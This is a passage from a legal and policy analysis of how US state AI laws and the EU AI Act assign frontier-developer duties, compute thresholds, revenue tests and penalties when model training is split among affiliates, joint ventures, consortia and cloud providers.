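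Control of risk is harder to prove. Fairchild's status followed from its contract, but control depends on who attended which meetings and whether they understood what they were approving. Large companies spend heavily on documenting this for tax authorities and often end up in disputes anyway. The test also concerns commercial risk, and a customer may watch closely whether the model will sell but ignore whether it can help someone attack a power grid. An AI law would therefore have to specify control over safety decisions. Under a test based only on control, P could also escape responsibility by staying deliberately ignorant, which would leave C solely responsible. This is a reason to use control to add developers but not to excuse them.

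### What a compute provider can see

C is not the developer in a bare rental, but it has useful records that come from outside P's group. Several researchers have proposed making compute providers keep and share such records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took the idea from banking, where banks must verify their clients' identities and report suspicious clients. Under their scheme, providers would check the identity of any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and tell the US government about those who match an official high-risk profile.

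Egan and Heim note that providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert this to operations. The conversion is rough, though. At the efficiencies that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, A's 84 million chip-hours could mean between 4.5×10^25 and 1.05×10^26 operations, so C could not tell from the bill alone whether A had passed the American threshold. B's range is wider, from 3×10^25 to 1.2×10^26.

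Providers can learn more about a customer's workload if they also use technical data on how hard the machines are working. Heim and colleagues judge that providers with such data could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and inference, and estimate the operations used, without reading the customer's code. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise because it alternates between inference, in which the model produces many attempts, and training, in which it learns from them.

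Providers can see what data a customer trains on, or whether it has run a particular safety test, only by looking at the customer's code and data. For a divided run, the more serious limit is that C cannot confirm that B started from A's weights, though it can measure both jobs. C could learn that P owns both customers if its identity check covered ownership, as banks' checks often do. A regulator who knew that two sister companies had each used nearly 10^26 operations would at least know whom to question. If A and B had rented from different providers, someone would need to combine the providers' records. Seferis and Fist conclude that recognising a run spread over several providers is probably feasible if all of them check their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body.

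Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce rules as well as keep records. A provider could refuse to supply compute above a threshold until the customer proved that it had notified the government, and could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Cutting off an account is easy, and unlike an exported chip, rented compute can be withdrawn at any time. But a provider cannot currently block one particular model without inspecting the customer's work.

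One objection is that developers might move their training to countries without such rules, which is why both papers call for international cooperation. Another is that the rules could expose confidential information, especially where the provider is also a rival. Anthropic would have good reason to object if SpaceX had to study its workloads closely. Simple totals, sent only to the government, would reveal much less.

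The checks work only if the provider is independent of the developer. In Variant 2, C owns the machines and trains the model on them, so no outsider has records to compare with C's own. The same is true of any laboratory with its own data centre. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these companies too, so that nobody can avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. But a company's reports on itself would add little to what it would have to declare anyway as a developer.

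### American reporting rules that stalled

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Commerce to require reports both from companies developing powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. The owners would have to disclose where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

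In September of that year the bureau proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). US companies and individuals would have had to notify it every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planning one within six months. The same applied to anyone acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, safety tests and who owned and held the weights, and companies would have had 30 days to reply. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

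Because the rule used the word "conducting", C would have had to report the run in Variant 2, and P probably would not. The main example would have been less certain. The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether stages at two companies make one run. If they did, A, B and P might have had to report together, because the proposed definition of a company included any "organized group of persons".

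The cluster duty might not have covered any of this. It applied only to clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 of the Nvidia chips in the running example, and 50,000 chips could complete both stages in about seven months. C could have trained a model above the model threshold on a cluster that it did not have to report. Cluster reports would have shown the government where the largest capacity was and whom to ask about the customers using it, but not which models were trained on it.

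In January 2024 the department had also proposed a know-your-customer rule, summarised in AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, they would also have had to report any deal with a foreign person if they knew it could result in training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Being aware of a high probability of that result would have counted as knowing, so a provider could not have protected itself by declining to ask. The rule would not have applied to an American customer such as P.

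Neither proposal appears to have become final. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the main basis for the quarterly reports, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the bureau's spring 2025 agenda still listed that rule at the final stage. Egan and Heim had wanted a scheme that could also support domestic safety rules. California came close to one with SB 1047, which was vetoed. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and ask whether they intended to train one, which SB 53 does not require.

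Congress has since concentrated on China. In January 2026 the House took up a bill to extend export controls from the sale of advanced chips to their remote use (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. It would let cloud companies tell the Department of Commerce when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, but would not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither bill seems likely to produce a report about P, A or B if they are ordinary American companies, so a state regulator who wanted C's records would have to know to ask for them.

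## Joint ventures and consortia that no single member controls

In Variant 1, A and B each own half of a joint venture, J, and neither can outvote the other. Suppose A has $400 million in yearly revenue, B has $300 million, and J is new and has none.

A and B can organise the work in two ways. If J hires the engineers, rents C's machines and performs all 1.5×10^26 operations, J clearly trained the model. J is then a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, and the provider in the EU if it releases the model there under its own name. Whether J is a *large* frontier developer depends on whose revenue counts alongside its own.

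The partners could instead sign a contract under which A pre-trains the model with 9×10^25 operations, B adds the other 6×10^25, and both may use the result. The contract creates no company for them to own, so ownership tests cannot apply. As in the main example, neither partner reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations by its own work, but here there is no P to consider instead.

Many real ventures probably fall in between. J might exist mainly on paper, with two employees, while staff from A and B do the training. Wolters Kluwer's *Jurisdictional issues in deals involving joint ventures* describes a merger case in which the EU's General Court looked past a joint venture to its parents because they had valued the deal, negotiated its structure and set the price. An AI regulator could similarly find out who chose the model's size, negotiated with C and decided when to stop. If executives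 at A and B did all of this, J's name on the rental contract should carry little weight.

### The coordinator in the EU

The European Commission (2025) usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but allows that the consortium itself might be. The consortium could qualify because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes an "agency or other body", so it may not need to be a company. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) contained nearly the same wording in April 2025, and neither version has a rule for choosing between the two. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the answer depends on the members' "contractual arrangements". Contracts are an obvious place to look, but the Commission doesn't mention them here.

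The Commission also does not define "coordinator". In EU research grants, the coordinator is the member that reports to the funder and distributes the money to the other members. Charles University in Prague has this role in OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project in which about twenty universities, companies and computing centres are developing open language models. A university in this role may have no power over the security of weights on another member's supercomputer.

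Location may also influence the choice of coordinator. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before it releases a model. An American laboratory and a European university might therefore name the university as coordinator just to avoid having to appoint one.

The consortium case fits Variant 1 poorly, since A and B do the development themselves. If A alone releases the model, A is probably the provider. If both release it under their own names, timing could matter, because placing a model on the market means making it available there for the *first* time. If B releases it a day after A, B could argue that A had already placed it on the market. A regulator could reply that B should still count as a provider, because it also developed the model and offers it under its own name.

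### What "acting in concert" requires

The New York State Senate's definition of a "person" lists joint ventures. J would count as a person anyway because it is a company, so the inclusion of joint ventures matters more for the contract between A and B. American courts can find a joint venture even if nobody has registered one, provided the parties combine their resources for a single project and share its profits and management. If A and B split the model's revenue and both approve the training plan, their contract may create a joint venture, and that venture would have used all 1.5×10^26 operations. The argument for a joint venture is weaker if A and B each take a copy of the weights and compete for customers.

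New York's other route is the "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase much older than AI regulation. A political ethics law that California voters approved in 1974 defines a person in almost the same words. The drafters of the AI bills may have copied that definition, which is now in the California Government Code's *Section 82047* (2025). The California Financial Code's *section 31048* uses the phrase more narrowly, counting people who act in concert as one person only when the issue is who controls a company.

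Takeover law has the most developed definitions of acting in concert, because friendly buyers could otherwise divide a large shareholding among themselves and each stay below the threshold for special duties. Under the British Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6B* (2022), people act in concert if they co-operate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to gain control of a company or to defeat a bid for one. The European Union's *Directive 2004/25/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) similarly covers an agreement that is "either express or tacit". According to HSF Kramer's *Changes to the Takeover Code* (2023), the Panel treats the members as a single person, so a share purchase by one can trigger a duty to make an offer for the whole company.

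American securities law may require even less. A&O Shearman's *The SEC adopts amendments to beneficial ownership reporting requirements* reports the SEC's view that investors can form a group without any agreement if they act in concert. Thompson Coburn's *Final rules issued amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G beneficial ownership reporting* (2023) explains that neither the statute nor the SEC's rules define a group, and that whether investors have formed one depends on all the relevant facts.

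Each of these definitions specifies a purpose, such as winning control of a company or dealing in its shares. New York's law specifies none, so a court would have to supply one, most naturally the training of the model. A and B have an express agreement to train one model together, which would satisfy even the British definition. If B merely downloads weights that A has published for anyone to use, they have no understanding. The case would be hard to decide if A published its weights after private talks in which B described its plans for more training and promised to share the results, because that could be an informal understanding.

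It is also unclear who belongs to such a group. The members of Nvidia and Mistral AI's coalition, for example, all co-operate under some kind of agreement, but a company that only writes tests is not training a model. A regulator could sensibly limit the group to members that perform part of the training or have a say in how it is done. This limit would also affect the revenue test. If the group is the developer, its revenue is presumably the sum of its members' revenues, so a single data supplier with high revenue could push it over $500 million.

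### Half, 49% or a third

Under the American merger rules, a 50:50 company like J has two ultimate parents and belongs to both their groups. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corporations or unincorporated entities at time of formation*, two large corporations that each take half of a new one must both notify the government, but the new corporation need not.

The 50% test also covers ventures without shares. In an FTC example, a charitable foundation and a university set up a non-profit hospital, and each is entitled to half of any surplus. Each controls the hospital, even though they avoid calling the surplus a profit. A laboratory and a university that founded a non-profit AI institute on the same terms would each control it.

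Under this test, a partner with 49% normally does not control the venture, and neither does any of three equal partners. But an investor can control a venture with three equal partners by controlling two of them. In another of the FTC's examples, one investor has a right to half the profits of two of the three partners. It controls both of them, and through them two-thirds of the venture, although it will receive only a third of the venture's profits.

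Under EU merger law, two or more parents have *joint control* of a venture if each can block its strategic decisions, so that they must agree. The European Commission (2008) explains this test in a notice that Chambers still relied on in its 2026 guide. Equal votes are enough to meet the test. A smaller partner can also share control if it can veto the budget, the business plan or senior appointments. A veto over winding up the company does not count, because it is ordinary investor protection. In some industries, a veto over technology or major investments counts. For J, a veto over how much compute to buy could be as important as one over the budget.

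Three equal partners who decide by simple majority do not have joint control, because any two can outvote the third and the alliances may shift. Very exceptionally, the Commission finds joint control without vetoes, for instance when each partner supplies something vital. If only one partner's engineers could run the training and only the other had the data, neither could easily override the other. But when the Commission adds up turnover, it ignores such practical dependence and looks for legal rights, which it can verify more easily.

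If J is one of the companies in a merger, the Commission counts J's turnover and the whole turnover of every parent that shares control. The table applies this approach and the American 50% test to the revenue thresholds in the state AI laws. In the last row, a third partner, D, has $200 million in revenue.

| Who owns J | Revenue counted with J, US 50% test | EU approach, no special vetoes | EU approach, every partner can veto the budget |
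|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | $700 million | $700 million | $700 million |
| A 51%, B 49% | $400 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| A, B and D, a third each | $0 | $0 | $900 million |

J is a large frontier developer wherever the figure exceeds $500 million. The partners could avoid having to publish a safety framework under the American test by selling B's last percentage point to A, even though the same engineers would be training the same model. British takeover law would be harder to avoid this way, because the Takeover Panel's *RS 2022/2* (2022) introduced a presumption that a company acts in concert with any company in which it holds 30% or more of the share capital. That presumption covers every owner in the table.

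The state laws do not settle which approach applies. Under the securities definition, J could argue that nobody controls it and it has no affiliates, because a 50% partner can block a plan but not impose one. A court might well reject this, since A and B together plainly direct J, but the state laws do not mention joint control.

New York's disclosure rules also depend on how ownership is split. A privately held large frontier developer must file a statement listing everyone who owns at least 5% of it. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement has to list only those who own 50% or more. So if A is a listed company that owns 51% of J, J's statement need not mention B.

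### Why dividing the total works for revenue but not for compute

A venture's revenue can also count toward its parents' totals. Suppose J now earns $600 million a year from outside customers, and A, which has trained a frontier model of its own, earns $150 million. If J is A's affiliate, the state laws add all of J's revenue to A's, which brings A's total to $750 million and makes it a large frontier developer. B would also have to count the same $600 million if it had trained a frontier model.

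The European Commission avoids this double counting by dividing a venture's turnover equally among the parents that share control, whatever their shareholdings. A would count $300 million from J, for a total of $450 million, and stay below the threshold. A partner with a 30% stake and a veto would also count half.

A's published accounts would not settle the matter, because companies often report joint ventures by the *equity method*. This method shows the owner's share of the venture's profit as a single item and leaves out the venture's revenues and costs. HMRC's *Multinational Top-up Tax and Domestic Top-up Tax*, a British tax manual, explains that a venture reported this way is not a member of its owner's consolidated group. A regulator who looked only at A's group revenue would find $150 million.

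An equal division makes sense for money, where the aim is to measure how large each parent is, but it would be a poor rule for compute. Half of J's 1.5×10^26 operations is 7.5×10^25, so neither A nor B would reach the threshold, and adding a third partner would lower each share to 5×10^25. The American approach of attributing the whole venture to both parents is better here. Counting the operations twice does no harm if the aim is to find everyone responsible for the model.

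### Models that several organisations have trained

Consortia and volunteers have trained several well-documented models. Most of the compute figures below come from the usual rule of thumb for pre-training.

| Model | Who trained it | Size and training data | Training compute | Who released and documented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers | 176 billion parameters, 366 billion tokens | 3.9×10^23 | BigScience, through Hugging Face |
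| Mistral NeMo (2024) | Mistral AI and Nvidia | 12 billion parameters, data undisclosed | Unpublished | Both companies |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect, on about 30 contributors' machines | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6×10^22 | Prime Intellect |
| Apertus (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | The three institutions together |
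| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI and participants who joined over the internet | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8×10^23 | Covenant AI |

All of them are below both thresholds, so none would make anyone a frontier developer in the American states or carry the EU's systemic-risk duties. Mistral NeMo would have needed about 140 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^25 operations, far more than developers were known to use at the time. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI and Cursor trained before they had the same owner, may be an exception among jointly trained models, because Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 operations.

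BLOOM is the hardest case for the EU's consortium rule. BigScience described itself as neither a consortium nor an incorporated entity, so it is doubtful that any "body" could be the provider. Hugging Face, an AI company, started the project with two French public computing organisations and also hosts the model. Coordinating the project might make it the provider, though hosting alone would not. The answer matters because BLOOM is large enough to count as a general-purpose model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

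Apertus is an easier case because its developers planned for the AI Act and published documentation for it. The supercomputing centre belongs to ETH Zurich, which leaves two institutions, both owned by the Swiss federal government. A simple common-control test might therefore treat them as one group. In merger law, however, the FTC's rules do not combine two corporations just because the same foreign state controls them, and the European Commission combines state-owned businesses only if they share an independent centre of decision-making. Providers of open models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt from some duties, including appointing an EU representative. A successor to Apertus trained with about 60% more compute would lose that exemption, and the two institutions would need to settle which of them was the provider.

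When volunteers contribute to a training run, whether someone organises them matters more than how many there are. Prime Intellect chose INTELLECT-1's design and data, ran the software that combined the contributors' work, and released the result. The contributors supplied machines, much as C does in a bare rental, so it is natural to treat Prime Intellect as the developer.

At its peak, INTELLECT-1 ran on 112 chips. If those were the chips in the running example, working at 30% of their maximum speed, they would need about 95 years to perform 10^26 operations. A volunteer run would therefore have to be far larger to cross the American threshold. If such a run had no organiser and its participants used pseudonyms, New York could perhaps call them a group acting in concert, but it would have trouble finding them.

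### One coordinator or every member

Naming a coordinator gives the regulator and the members a single contact, which helps when something goes wrong and a report is due within 72 hours. But the coordinator may lack the knowledge or money to do what the law requires. Teichmann (2026) argues that duties under the AI Act should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A university that administers a grant may have much less of each than the company that runs the training. The members might even choose the weakest among them as coordinator for that reason.

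Making every member responsible is safer for the public. A would have a reason to check B's security before handing over the weights, and a regulator could still turn to one partner if the other closed down. But some useful partners would stay away. A university department that contributes a dataset cannot inspect the whole training run, and its lawyers may advise it not to take part.

Financial regulators have faced the same problem with shareholders who work together. *Acting in concert and collaborative shareholder engagement* quotes EU guidelines under which supervisors should not apply their acting-in-concert rules in a way that discourages co-operation on good corporate governance. An AI regulator could issue similar guidance for members that only contribute data, share research or test a model.

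New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI, so it can cover Cornell but not Stanford. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities with a shared computing centre. If a New York university performed B's 6×10^25 operations as academic research, A could argue that only its own 9×10^25 count, and the finished model might have no frontier developer. The exemption would be safer if it removed the university's duties but still counted its operations in the total.

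A compromise would let the members name a coordinator to file the reports but keep every major member responsible for them. A major member could be one that performed at least 10% of the training or could veto the training plan or the release. A and B would both qualify in Variant 1, while a department that supplied data would only have to give the coordinator accurate information. A percentage alone would not be enough, because sixteen equal partners would each perform just over 6% of the training, so none would reach the threshold. For a consortium like that, or a volunteer run, the law could hold responsible whoever chose the training plan and approved the final weights.

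## Which company in a group owes the duty and pays the penalty

Even when a law clearly identifies the developer, that company may be unable to do what the law requires. Suppose A pre-trains the model with 1.1×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer on its own, and P's $2 billion in revenue makes A a large one. A has a few dozen researchers and no income. P pays A's bills, and P's executives decide when the model goes on sale. A must publish and follow a safety framework for a release it does not control, and anyone the model injures can sue A, but A has almost no money to pay damages.

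### Where the state laws put duties and penalties

The New York State Senate's amended text puts the main duties on the developer, not on its affiliates. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from a *large* frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. How much A has to do and whether it can face this penalty therefore depend on P's revenue, although P itself owes nothing. California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Illinois, too, places its duties on the developer.

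This is awkward when the parent makes the decisions. A's framework has to describe how A reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. If P's executives released the model over the objections of A's safety team, A might owe a penalty and P would not. The incident rules have a similar gap. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. If an engineer at P discovers one and tells nobody at A, A can argue that the 72 hours have not started.

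The penalties are small. The maximum for a first violation is about half a percent of the cost of A's machine time, which would be about $206 million at $2 per chip-hour. P would probably pay the penalty to keep the project going. A's lack of money matters more if the model causes serious harm and the victims sue. New York's act gives them no new right to sue, but leaves their rights under other laws intact. It also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A could argue that P was responsible, but the clause does not make P liable.

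### New York's ownership statement

New York's office for frontier AI will at least be able to find out who owns A. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The statement also includes every name the developer does business under. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

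When a private developer has a publicly traded parent, the looser rule for publicly traded companies, which covers only owners of 50% or more, also seems to apply. The act does not specify which rule prevails. This makes no difference for A, because P owns all of it.

The office would learn from A's statement that P owns A, and could then ask which other companies P owns and what they earn. The list of former owners would be useful if P had sold most of a subsidiary to take it out of the group. The renewal rule may be the most valuable part for divided runs, because A would have to file again if it transferred the model to B. But P could avoid that filing by having A keep ownership of the model and license it to B.

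But only large frontier developers have to file. In the main example, where A stops at 9×10^25 operations, neither A nor B is likely to be one, so the office would probably receive no statement from the group. A list of shareholders is also weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The office can prescribe what else the statement must contain, so it could require the developer to name whoever approves training runs and releases, and that person's employer. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so the ban on operating without a current statement is a better reason to file.

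### Two ways to reach the parent

American courts can hold a parent company responsible in two main ways, which *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes as derivative and direct liability. Derivative liability requires *piercing the corporate veil*, the rare step of disregarding a subsidiary's separate existence because of fraud or similar misuse. The details vary by state, but judges often consider whether the parent mixed its money with the subsidiary's or left the subsidiary with too little capital for its business.

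A's empty bank account would help a regulator who tried this, but it would probably not be enough, because limiting losses is an ordinary and lawful reason to set up a subsidiary. The case would be much stronger if P had emptied the account after hearing about an investigation.

Under direct liability, a parent company answers for its own acts, and the corporate veil stays in place. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), reproduced on FindLaw, about a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, formed a wholly owned subsidiary in 1965 to buy the plant, and sold the subsidiary seven years later. The next owner went bankrupt. Officials found thousands of leaking drums of waste on the site, and the cleanup plan was expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The subsidiary no longer existed by the time the government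 sued, so the government had to seek the money from someone else.

Federal law made anyone who "operated" a polluting facility liable for the cleanup. The trial court found the parent company, CPC, liable largely because it owned the whole subsidiary and had placed its own executives in senior jobs there. The Supreme Court held that controlling a subsidiary does not make the parent an operator. The parent must have run the facility itself, in particular its waste handling or environmental compliance.

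People often work for both a parent and its subsidiary, and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal corporate practice, for instance if it plainly harms the subsidiary and benefits the parent. The presumption doesn't cover someone who works only for the parent, but that person can still monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without making the parent an operator. The test is whether the involvement is "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

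CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, G.R.D. Williams, had no position at the subsidiary, but he told it how to respond to regulators. The Court thought this was enough to raise the question of CPC's own liability and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide.

### P's staff and A's training run

*Bestfoods* interpreted one federal pollution law, so it would not bind a state court reading an AI law. But its reasoning rests on general principles of company law, and "trained" describes an activity, much as "operated" does. On this approach, a regulator would have to show that P itself trained the model, and proving that P controlled A would not be enough.

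| What happens | Whose act it probably is |
|---|---|
| P's board approves A's budget for renting chips | A's, with ordinary oversight by P |
| P's finance staff review A's spending every month | A's, with ordinary oversight by P |
| A director of both companies votes at A's board meeting to extend the run | A's, unless there is evidence that the director was acting for P |
| P's research chief, who has no job at A, chooses the training data and decides when to stop | P's |
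| P's policy director, who has no job at A, decides what A tells regulators about an incident | Perhaps P's, as with Williams at CPC |

The fourth row could also make P a frontier developer in the main example, where neither subsidiary is one. If P's research chief directs both A's stage and B's, P has arguably trained the whole model and used all 1.5×10^26 operations through the staff it sent to run both stages. P would then be a frontier developer in its own right in California and New York, so the regulator would not need to pierce the corporate veil or add up affiliates' compute. To prove P's role, the regulator would need the training logs and the research chief's messages, and it would still have to persuade a court that directing someone else's use of rented machines counts as using them.

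One drawback of the test is that P can lower this risk by not getting involved in A's run. If P has an experienced safety team, it might keep that team away from the run because its lawyers worry that detailed advice would make P look like the developer. This would protect P but make the run less safe. A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying that safety advice alone does not make a parent a developer. It could also make the parent responsible whether or not it gets involved, as EU competition law usually does.

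### The European presumption

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", and a single undertaking can include several companies. Under the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), if a subsidiary breaks the rules and its parent owns all its shares, the European Commission may presume that the parent exercised a decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The Commission can then hold the parent liable for the fine together with the subsidiary, without showing that the parent took part in the breach. The presumption also applies to a parent that holds "almost all" the shares, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

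The case concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The Commission fined five companies in the Akzo Nobel group €20.99 million, including the group's top parent company, which had not participated in the cartel. The parent argued that its subsidiaries largely set their own commercial policy, and that the Commission should have to prove otherwise. The Court disagreed. It also rejected the argument that only decisions about matters such as prices and distribution were relevant, because any economic, organisational or legal link between the companies could be relevant too.

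The law firm Constantine Cannon's commentary *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU’s Akzo Nobel Case* calls the result directly contrary to American law, which presumes that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts. In the United States, a regulator would need internal records to show that P's staff ran A's training. Under the *Akzo Nobel* rule, the regulator would need only A's share register, and P would have to prove that A acted independently. The Commission argued in the case that putting the burden of proof on the companies was logical because they have the information about how they work internally. That argument is at least as strong for AI training, where outsiders rarely see who approved a run.

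The presumption has two limits for divided runs. If P sold 51% of B to B's employees, the presumption would no longer apply to B, and the regulator would have to prove P's influence from its contracts with B. The presumption also makes a parent liable only when a subsidiary has broken a rule. If neither A nor B is a developer, neither has broken a rule that P could answer for. To cover such a run, the law would have to treat the undertaking itself as the developer and count its companies' operations on the model together.

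### Whether EU fines on model providers follow the group

The AI Act sets specific fines for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a page with the Act's text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

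Article 101 does not specify whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a group. If A is the provider and only A's turnover counts, the maximum fine is €15 million, or about $17 million, because A has no turnover. If P's $2 billion also counts, the maximum is 3% of that, or $60 million. The difference can be much larger. For SpaceX, 3% of the group's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion is $561 million, while 3% of its AI segment's $3.2 billion is $96 million.

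The wording favours counting only the company's own turnover. The definition of a provider begins with "a natural or legal person" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*). Article 99, which covers other violations of the Act, sets a percentage of worldwide turnover "if the offender is an undertaking" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), but Article 101 never mentions undertakings. The European Commission's procedural rules for fines under Article 101 do not settle the question, because they refer only to "the provider" and do not define turnover (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026).

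Data-protection law takes the opposite approach. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a fine against ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 35,000 former customers for too long. A Danish trial court had based the fine on ILVA's own turnover. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the Court of Justice held that "undertaking" means the same in data-protection law as in competition law. The maximum fine therefore depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, which can be a corporate group. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* explains that the Court went further than its Advocate General, who advises it before judgment and would have considered group turnover only if the parent was involved in the violation.

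The ruling may not carry over to Article 101, because the data-protection rules use the word "undertaking" and their preamble refers to its meaning in competition law. ILVA also leaves open who has to pay. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* notes that the group's finances are relevant to the size of the fine, but the authority still imposes it on the company that handled the data. A court that applied the ruling to AI could allow a $60 million fine on A without giving the Commission any claim against P, and the larger fine would achieve little if A could not pay it.

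### The dispute over X

A pending case may settle more of this question than the data-protection ruling. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law also puts its duties on a "provider". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, its parent X Holdings, X Holdings' own parent X.AI Holdings, and Elon Musk personally. The Commission reasoned that a provider can consist of several legal persons and their controlling shareholder, and relied on the competition cases about wholly owned subsidiaries.

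If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, P, A and B could together be the provider of one model. They would share the fine, and P's turnover would count toward the maximum. The example also resembles AI development in practice, since X.AI Holdings was the parent of the company that develops Grok.

X.AI Holdings asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. According to the summary in EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), the company argues that the single-unit doctrine belongs to competition law and that nothing in the Digital Services Act extends it to platforms. It also argues that the Commission found no misuse of the corporate form and fined the company for a period before it existed. The objection that the doctrine lacks a legislative basis would apply equally to Article 101 of the AI Act.

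In September the US government applied to join two related cases on the side of X and Musk. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission brought in American companies with no connection to the platform and calls the corporate veil "fundamental to the U.S. economic and legal system". The EU replied that it was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

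The narrower reading of Article 101 has better support in the text, but P would be unwise to rely on it until the court rules. P could also be the provider itself, whether or not the group counts as one economic unit, if it had A and B develop the model and released it under its own name. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can use its procedural rules to order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. That would hurt the group even if A had little money.

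### The names on the documents

Public compliance documents often do not identify the legal person making the commitments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that providers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's 2025 list of signatories uses familiar names such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies also generally publish their safety frameworks under a trade name. Google's AI researchers, for example, publish as Google DeepMind, while Google LLC and the British company DeepMind Technologies Limited are separate legal persons. The terms of service for European users are more exact and typically name an Irish subsidiary, such as OpenAI Ireland or Meta Platforms Ireland. European users may therefore have a contract only with a company that trained nothing.

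SpaceXAI, the name on Grok 4.5's model card, is a single company, but that does not establish whether Cursor, which helped train the model, has duties of its own. If both companies are frontier developers, each needs to file its own report or be able to rely on the other's.

New York's transparency report does little to identify the responsible company. It must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer and facts about the model, but need not give the developer's legal name. A model card can serve as the report. The separate ownership statement must identify the developer, but only large developers file one. The transparency report could also list the legal name of every company that trained the model. This would take almost no effort and would let a regulator or an injured person know whom to approach.

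### How far liability should reach

Limited liability lets people invest in a risky business without risking everything they own. Without it, P might refuse to fund A, or a pension fund with 1% of P might have to study A's safety tests. Limited liability also lets lenders judge a company by its own assets. A bank that lends to a supermarket subsidiary of P does not expect a penalty over a chatbot to put its loan at risk. These are good arguments against making every affiliate pay, and they are strongest for minority investors, such as Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

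They are weaker for a parent that owns all of the developer. P's own shareholders would still have limited liability if P were liable for A's conduct, and P can choose A's managers, read its test results and stop its work. The people most exposed to A's mistakes may never have dealt with it. A landlord or lender can demand a guarantee from P before signing a contract with A, but the victim of a cyberattack cannot. In the Muskegon case, the public faced a large cleanup bill after the company that had caused much of the pollution was gone.

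A rebuttable presumption would fit wholly owned developers. P would be liable together with A unless P showed that A made its own decisions about training and release. P's supermarkets would not be liable, although a court could still count their revenue when setting the maximum fine. For partly owned companies, the regulator would have to prove that the investor directed the work.

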